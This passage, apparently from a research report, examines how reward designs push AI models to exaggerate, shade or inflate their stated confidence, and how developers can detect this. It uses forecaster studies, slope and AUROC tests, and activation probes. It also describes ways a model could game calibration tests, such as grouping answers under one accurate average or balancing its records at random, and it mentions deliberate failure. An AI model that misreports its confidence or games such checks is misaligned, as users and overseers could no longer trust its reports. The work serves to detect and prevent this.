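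The closest experiment is LACIE, the listener-aware training described earlier, which made confidence more informative. However, it ranked accepted wrong answers lowest, whereas the fee in the Confidence Game is the same for right and wrong answers. Rewarding acceptance is therefore not always harmful, and the result may depend on how accepted errors are treated. Repeating the LACIE experiment with a reward for acceptance alone would test this.

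### Tying the reward to the outcome

Rewarding the model only when it succeeds doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the model has a 30% chance of succeeding at a hard task, it still earns 30% of the reward on average when the user delegates the task, and nothing when she doesn't. To remove the incentive, the model must also lose reward when it fails.

One solution is to reward the model with the user's gain or loss from delegating. In the running example, the user gets 5 by doing the task herself. Delegating leaves her with 10 − 2 = 8 if the model succeeds, a gain of 3, and −2 if it fails, a loss of 7. The model's expected reward is then 2 for an easy task and −4 for a hard one, so it does best when she delegates only the easy ones. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites a general result of this kind by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020): an expert who chooses the action and earns a reward proportional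 to the resulting benefit will choose the best action.

The ratio of 7 to 3 is the penalty for errors that corresponds to an abstention threshold of 70%. Like any single threshold, it rewards the right decision without requiring an exact probability. With a Brier penalty added, the reward also depends on the exact probability reported. The two parts of the reward don't conflict, because a truthful report also leads the user to the decision that earns the model more. The designer needs to know how much failures harm the user, because a reward built for someone who can easily correct mistakes would be too lenient for someone who can't.

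### Random checks of declined tasks

A user who declines a task never learns whether the model could have done it. A developer can collect this missing data by running a random sample of declined tasks and dividing their scores by the chance of selection, as in the repair example. If the developer checks one declined task in twenty, each checked task counts twenty times.

This keeps a model from avoiding a bad score by discouraging the user from delegating. It also gives the developer an unbiased estimate of how often "low" reports are right. The checks needn't put anyone at risk, since the developer can often run declined tasks in a test environment. But they don't remove the reward for being used, and they add no information about tasks the model gets by falsely reporting "high", because the user already sees those outcomes. The reward for use therefore still needs to be paired with a penalty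 for failure or a deduction like the mayor's.

### Charging for measured miscalibration

Another approach is to compare a model's claims with its record and penalize the difference. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, study a platform that gains whenever a customer buys but incurs a penalty that grows with the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The penalty represents damage to the platform's reputation. Their example is the property website Redfin, which labelled houses "hot homes" if it gave them at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 of these homes and found that only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

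When the penalty for miscalibration is low, the platform makes more extreme claims in its best equilibrium, and the customer doesn't always act on them. When the penalty is high, the customer can take the platform's forecasts at face value. But calibrated forecasts can still hide most of what the platform knows, because the platform can group good and bad products under one accurate average.

The same thing can happen with confidence reports. Suppose again that 60% of a model's tasks are easy and 40% are hard. The model could report 70% on all the easy tasks and three-quarters of the hard ones, and 30% on the remaining hard tasks. It would succeed on 70% of the tasks it rated 70%, so it would be perfectly calibrated and incur no penalty. If the user delegates whenever the report reaches 70%, the model gets 90% of the work. She gains nothing from delegating them, because a 70% chance of success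 is worth exactly as much to her as doing the task herself.

A Brier score applied to each answer would detect this grouping. Reporting 70% instead of 90% on an easy task adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, and reporting 70% instead of 30% on a hard one adds 0.16. The average increase across all tasks is 0.072, while a penalty for miscalibration alone would be zero. Developers who can score individual answers therefore have little reason to rely on a calibration penalty.

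Outsiders who see only a model's claims and results may have no way to detect inflated confidence except by comparing the two, which takes many results. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, the number of outcomes needed to detect inflation of size Δ is proportional to 1/Δ², or roughly a hundred outcomes for an excess of ten percentage points and ten thousand for an excess of one. A model could therefore overstate its confidence slightly for a long time before anyone had enough evidence to detect it.

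## Testing a trained model for distorted confidence

Even a well-designed reward can leave a model with distorted confidence reports, so developers need to test the trained model too. The simplest test requires only the model's reports and an answer key.

### The direction of the error

The error is the stated confidence minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 90% is a truthful report, nine answers in ten are right, with an error of −0.1, and one is wrong, with an error of +0.9, so the average error is zero. The same holds at every other level of confidence, so truthful reports are uncorrelated with their errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honest growth forecasts have the same property.

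A positive correlation means high reports are too high and low reports too low, which indicates exaggeration. A negative correlation means reports stay too close to the model's average accuracy (the base rate), which indicates shading. The table shows four hypothetical models that each answer 1,000 questions and state the same confidence values. The last four columns show how many answers are right.

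| Stated confidence | Answers | Truthful | Exaggerated | Shaded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 180 | 135 | 120 |
| 70% | 400 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 240 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 240 | 285 | 240 |
| Average error | | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Slope of error on report | | 0 | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |

The exaggerating model is right 60% of the time when it states 50%, and 80% of the time when it states 90%, so its average error is −0.10 at 50% and +0.10 at 90%. The covariance of error and report is 0.012 and the variance of the reports is 0.024, so the slope of error on report is 0.5. Each extra point of stated confidence corresponds to only half a point of accuracy, so the reports are twice as far from the average as they should be.

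A model whose confidence reports are all ten points too high has a slope of zero, so a developer needs to measure the average error as well as the slope.

With 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of the exaggerating model's slope is about 0.09, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. With 100 answers, the standard error would be 0.29, and a slope of 0.5 would be only weak evidence of exaggeration.

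Sorting the answers by whether they are right, instead of by stated confidence, gives a misleading result. The truthful model states an average confidence of 73% for its right answers and 62% for its wrong ones, so it would look underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second.

Shading toward a topic's base rate is easy to miss when a test pools several topics. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on one topic and 20% on another. Within each topic, its chance of being right is ten points above the average on half the questions and ten below on the rest, but it reports only half of that difference. On the easier topic, it states 85% where 90% would be truthful, and 75% where 70% would be. Regressing the error (report minus outcome) on the report gives a slope of −1 within each topic but only −0.03 across both, because most of the variation in the reports comes from the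 difference between topics. Measuring each report's distance from its topic's average fixes this, just as economists control for public expectations when they test forecasters.

### The same pattern without an incentive

A positive slope doesn't show that the reward caused the exaggeration. Suppose a model reads two articles that support its answer and treats them as independent evidence, although one was copied from the other. It may state 90% where 80% would be right, and it would make this mistake under any reward. The test compares reports with outcomes, so it can't distinguish a model that misreports its chance of being right from one that misjudges it.

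Random variation in the reports also produces a positive slope. If the stated confidence in an answer varies between samples, the highest reports will tend to be those that happened to land above the average for their answer. When half the variance in the reports is random, the slope is 0.5 even if the average report for each answer is truthful. Developers can reduce this effect by averaging several reports on the same answer.

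### What the test found in human forecasters

Most studies of professional forecasters have found exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues examined 1,318 forecasts of annual US growth that *Business Week* collected for 1972 to 2004, and found a correlation of 0.41 between forecasts and their errors. They estimated that forecasters gave their private signals a weight of 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have used 0.13. This corresponds to a slope of about 0.5, the same as for the exaggerating model above. They also estimated that competition accounted for almost all of the forecasters' motivation and reputation for almost none, but acknowledged that overconfidence would also fit the data.

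Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, studied 1.37 million forecasts of company earnings. They compared each forecast's error with its distance from the consensus, a weighted average of earlier forecasts. The overall slope was 0.19, which implies that analysts gave their private information about 1.2 times the efficient weight. The slope was 0.75 for forecasts above the consensus and −0.14 for those below it, so analysts exaggerated good news and understated bad news. A developer can also fit separate slopes to a model's confidence reports above and below the topic average, because one overall slope may hide opposite errors.

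*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) measured how often US analysts' earnings forecasts overshoot, which means falling above both the consensus and the actual earnings, or below both. Unbiased forecasts should overshoot half the time. An unexpected recession makes high forecasts overshoot more often and low ones less often, so the paper averaged the two rates to remove this effect. The average was above one half. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) used the same test and found a rate of about 60% for German analysts. It also cites a study by Zitzewitz of US forecasts from 1993 to 1999, which estimated that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4.

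The overshoot test doesn't work for confidence reports because the outcome is always 0 or 1. Even a truthful report of 90% is too high whenever the answer is wrong and too low whenever it is right.

Chen and Jiang also tried to separate incentives from overconfidence. They measured an analyst's ability by how often the forecasts fell on the same side of the consensus as the actual earnings, a measure that doesn't depend on how strongly the analyst exaggerates. Among analysts with similar track records, the less able ones exaggerated more. Overconfidence is hard to square with this result, because it should depend only on the track record. Analysts also exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where a bold forecast can generate more commission. Chen and Jiang concluded that incentives played a larger role than mistaken beliefs.

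Other evidence points toward herding or toward neither bias:

- Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011) describes a study by Jegadeesh and Kim of stock recommendations for 5,714 firms. Investors reacted more to changes that went against the consensus than to changes that moved toward it, which makes sense if they expect analysts to herd.
- Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found exaggeration in most industrial economies but herding in emerging markets and in times of high uncertainty.
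- *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers of brokerage houses as a natural experiment and finds an incentive to herd.
- Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, found that when a new forecast was one cent above another analyst's, that analyst raised their own by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. They found no support for career concerns as a cause of either herding or exaggeration.

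The same person can err in different directions on two forecasts. In *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026) found that analysts underreacted to information about a firm's earnings and overreacted to information about its capital spending. They explain both with a model in which analysts distort their own beliefs about how precise their information is. A language model may likewise overstate its confidence on one kind of question and understate it on another, so each kind needs a separate test.

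The statistical significance of these findings is also uncertain. Keane and Runkle, cited by Ottaviani and Sørensen, point out that one surprise in the economy can push every forecaster's error in the same direction. The 1,318 forecasts in the *Business Week* data cover only 33 years. Chen and Jiang allowed for shared errors by grouping forecasts for the same industry and quarter, which reduced their effective sample to about 0.33% of the forecasts. Similarly, 1,000 answers from a model provide much less evidence if they are ten samples for each of 100 questions, or if many depend on the same missing fact.

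### Changing the stakes

If the reward causes the distortion, changing the reward should change the reports. Economists have looked for this effect by comparing surveys that publish forecasters' names with anonymous ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies participants only by code numbers, so that they can give their real views without fear of embarrassment.

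Lamont found that forecasters in the *Business Week* survey, which publishes names, made more radical forecasts as they gained experience. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found results in that anonymous survey that contradicted Lamont's. He suggested that one theory could explain both results, given a difference in the surveys' methods. Ottaviani and Sørensen interpret his analysis as evidence that forecasters face similar incentives in named and anonymous surveys.

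Marinovic and colleagues found that the anonymous forecasts varied more than the named ones, although publicity is supposed to encourage bold forecasts. According to industry experts, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they had already prepared for publication. Broer and Kohlhas also found, in *Forecaster Misbehavior*, that anonymous forecasts overreact to new information, so hiding the names doesn't remove the bias.

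Gemmi and Valchev (2026) report a clearer difference in *Biased surveys*. Professional forecasters' survey responses exaggerated their true beliefs, but forecasts made without strategic incentives did not. The contrast with the anonymous surveys suggests that hiding a forecaster's name may not remove the bias if the forecaster has already prepared a number for clients.

Developers can run a cleaner comparison by asking the same model about the same answers twice. In one prompt they tell the model that nothing depends on its confidence report, and in the other they explain how a grader or user will act on it. As in the delegation experiment, stakes can make reports less informative as well as higher, so developers should compare the slope and AUROC along with the average. The control prompt should describe the same situation but offer a fixed payment, because the description alone may encourage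 high reports.

If a model's reported confidence changes when the stakes in the prompt change, the model is responding to those stakes. If it doesn't change, the reward may still have distorted it, because a model can learn in training to misreport its confidence whatever the prompt says. To test for this, the developer can train two copies of the model on different rewards, one of them a strictly proper score, and have both copies rate the same set of answers. The answers must be the same because training also changes what a model answers. If only one copy exaggerates its confidence, its reward is the likely cause, although the developer still has to rule out the training algorithm.

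### Other evidence of the model's confidence

Repeated samples, token probabilities and internal activations can each provide an estimate of the model's confidence that doesn't depend on the number it reports. The exaggerating model reported 90% confidence for 300 answers, of which 240 were right. Suppose a measure taken from its activations divides them into 200 answers with a strong signal, of which 184 were right, and 100 with a weak signal, of which 56 were right. The model then had information that could have separated answers that were 92% likely to be right from answers that were 56% likely, but it reported 90% for both. A better reward might bring this information into the reports. If both groups had been right 80% of the time, the measure would have added nothing, and the model might have no information about which answers were wrong.

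This comparison needs an answer key, because none of the three measures is the model's true belief. Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Token probabilities depend partly on wording, since a model may split probability between two ways of writing the same answer. A classifier trained on activations may learn which topics are difficult rather than detect the model's own assessment. Testing it on new topics helps reveal this.

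Liu and Cohan (2026) used repeated sampling to study verbal reports of confidence from 13 models on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each sentence, they calculated the share of further responses that didn't contradict it. They then averaged these shares for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely", to find out what it meant when a particular model used it. This method allows for models that use "perhaps" consistently but differently from people.

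For GPT-5, the meaning of a phrase on one set of questions predicted the sampling measure with an average error of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were lower, at 0.08 and 0.12. However, its phrases differed so little in meaning that a reader could learn little from which one it chose. Within a typical dataset, the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidence values was only about 8% of their mean.

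Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order across datasets, but this was partly due to the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Sampling confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the models' answers varied in consistency much more than their wording suggested.

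Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, examined the internals of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They gave it short stories in which an object was in one of three boxes. Some stories ruled out two boxes, which settled where the object was, while others ruled out only one. When two boxes remained possible, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when answering in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5.

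Mazzaccara and colleagues then identified 20 internal features that pushed the model toward words such as "might". Suppressing these features on cases that the model had handled correctly reduced its correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Strengthening them had very different effects on the three kinds of error:

| How the model expressed confidence | Errors before | Errors corrected |
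|---|---|---|
| Words such as "is" or "might" | 34 | 32 |
| An answer or "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The same model could therefore recognise that a question was unsettled and still give a score of 5. Its token probabilities showed no hesitation in the numerical errors, where it gave the score of 5 an average probability of 0.95. However, the model was prompted for a score but not an answer, so some of these scores may have meant it was certain that nobody could tell where the object was.

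Current models sometimes have information that their reports leave out. The evidence is strongest for small open models, where researchers can examine and change the activations. Work described earlier found that a pretrained model already held most of the information that calibration training taught it to express. Liu and Cohan's evidence for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is indirect because it rests on consistency between samples. The stated confidence can also be the better guide, as it was in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test.

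### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A model can pass a calibration test by always stating its average accuracy, and the correlation test doesn't detect this either. This works only if the stated average is correct, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing its average accuracy, provided it makes a long series of forecasts and sees each outcome before making the next one.

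Marinovic and colleagues describe a forecaster who states the probability of rain each day. A forecaster with a predictable method can fail badly, because it could rain after every forecast below 50% and be sunny after every other one. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing its forecasts partly at random.

One such method uses the forecaster's own record. Suppose it has rained on five more of the days given 60% than the forecasts implied, and on five fewer of the days given 70%. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70% for the next day. Rain would make the record at 60% worse and the record at 70% better, and a dry day would do the opposite. The expected effect on the total squared imbalance is almost the same either way, so the forecaster doesn't need to know whether rain is likely. By repeatedly balancing its records in this way, the forecaster can become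 almost perfectly calibrated over a long series, whatever the weather.

A model with fixed parameters that never sees the answer key can't use this method during a test. But a model could use it if developers kept training it on the test results or included its past scores in the prompt. The test should therefore use new questions and withhold the outcomes until the end.

A test for distorted confidence needs other measures besides calibration. The table compares the exaggerating model with a model that always states 70%. It also shows the exaggerating model after recalibration, which replaces its reports of 50% and 90% with 60% and 80%.

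| Reports | ECE | Brier penalty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated | 0.06 | 0.210 | 0.60 |
| Exaggerated, then recalibrated | 0 | 0.204 | 0.60 |
| Truthful model from the first table | 0 | 0.186 | 0.70 |

The constant report scores better than the exaggerated ones on ECE and the same on the Brier penalty, but AUROC shows that only the exaggerated reports help a reader find errors. A developer can remove the exaggeration after training by recalibrating the reports, which leaves AUROC unchanged. Recalibration can't make them as informative as the reports of the truthful model, which separates its right and wrong answers better.

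The developer should also measure accuracy on the same questions before and after training, because the other measures can miss deliberate failure. AUROC and the slope should be measured within each topic as well as overall, since a model can get a good overall AUROC just by giving lower confidence on harder topics.

### From the pattern to its cause

The table lists likely causes of each pattern in the reward or its use during training, along with other explanations to rule out.

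| Pattern | Likely cause in the reward | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High reports too high, low ones too low | Ranking, a linear score, or division by the spread of rewards | The model overrates its evidence, or its reports vary at random |
| Reports too close to the topic's average | A grader that judges how well informed the model is | The model underrates its evidence |
| All reports too high by a similar amount | A bonus for confident wording | The test questions are harder than those in training |
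| Almost every report near 100% | A reward that ignores confidence, or pays whenever a user accepts the answer | The model rarely tried lower numbers in training |
| Calibrated reports with only one or two values | A penalty for miscalibration alone, or repeated retraining of a grader that judges reputation | The model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones |
| Many reports just above a cut-off, such as 90% | A reward for reaching the cut-off | The model prefers round numbers |
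| Lower accuracy, with many wrong answers at 0% | Too little credit for right answers compared with the confidence score | The model can't answer the questions |
| Higher reports when the user agrees with the answer | A grader that favours agreement | The user's opinion is useful evidence |
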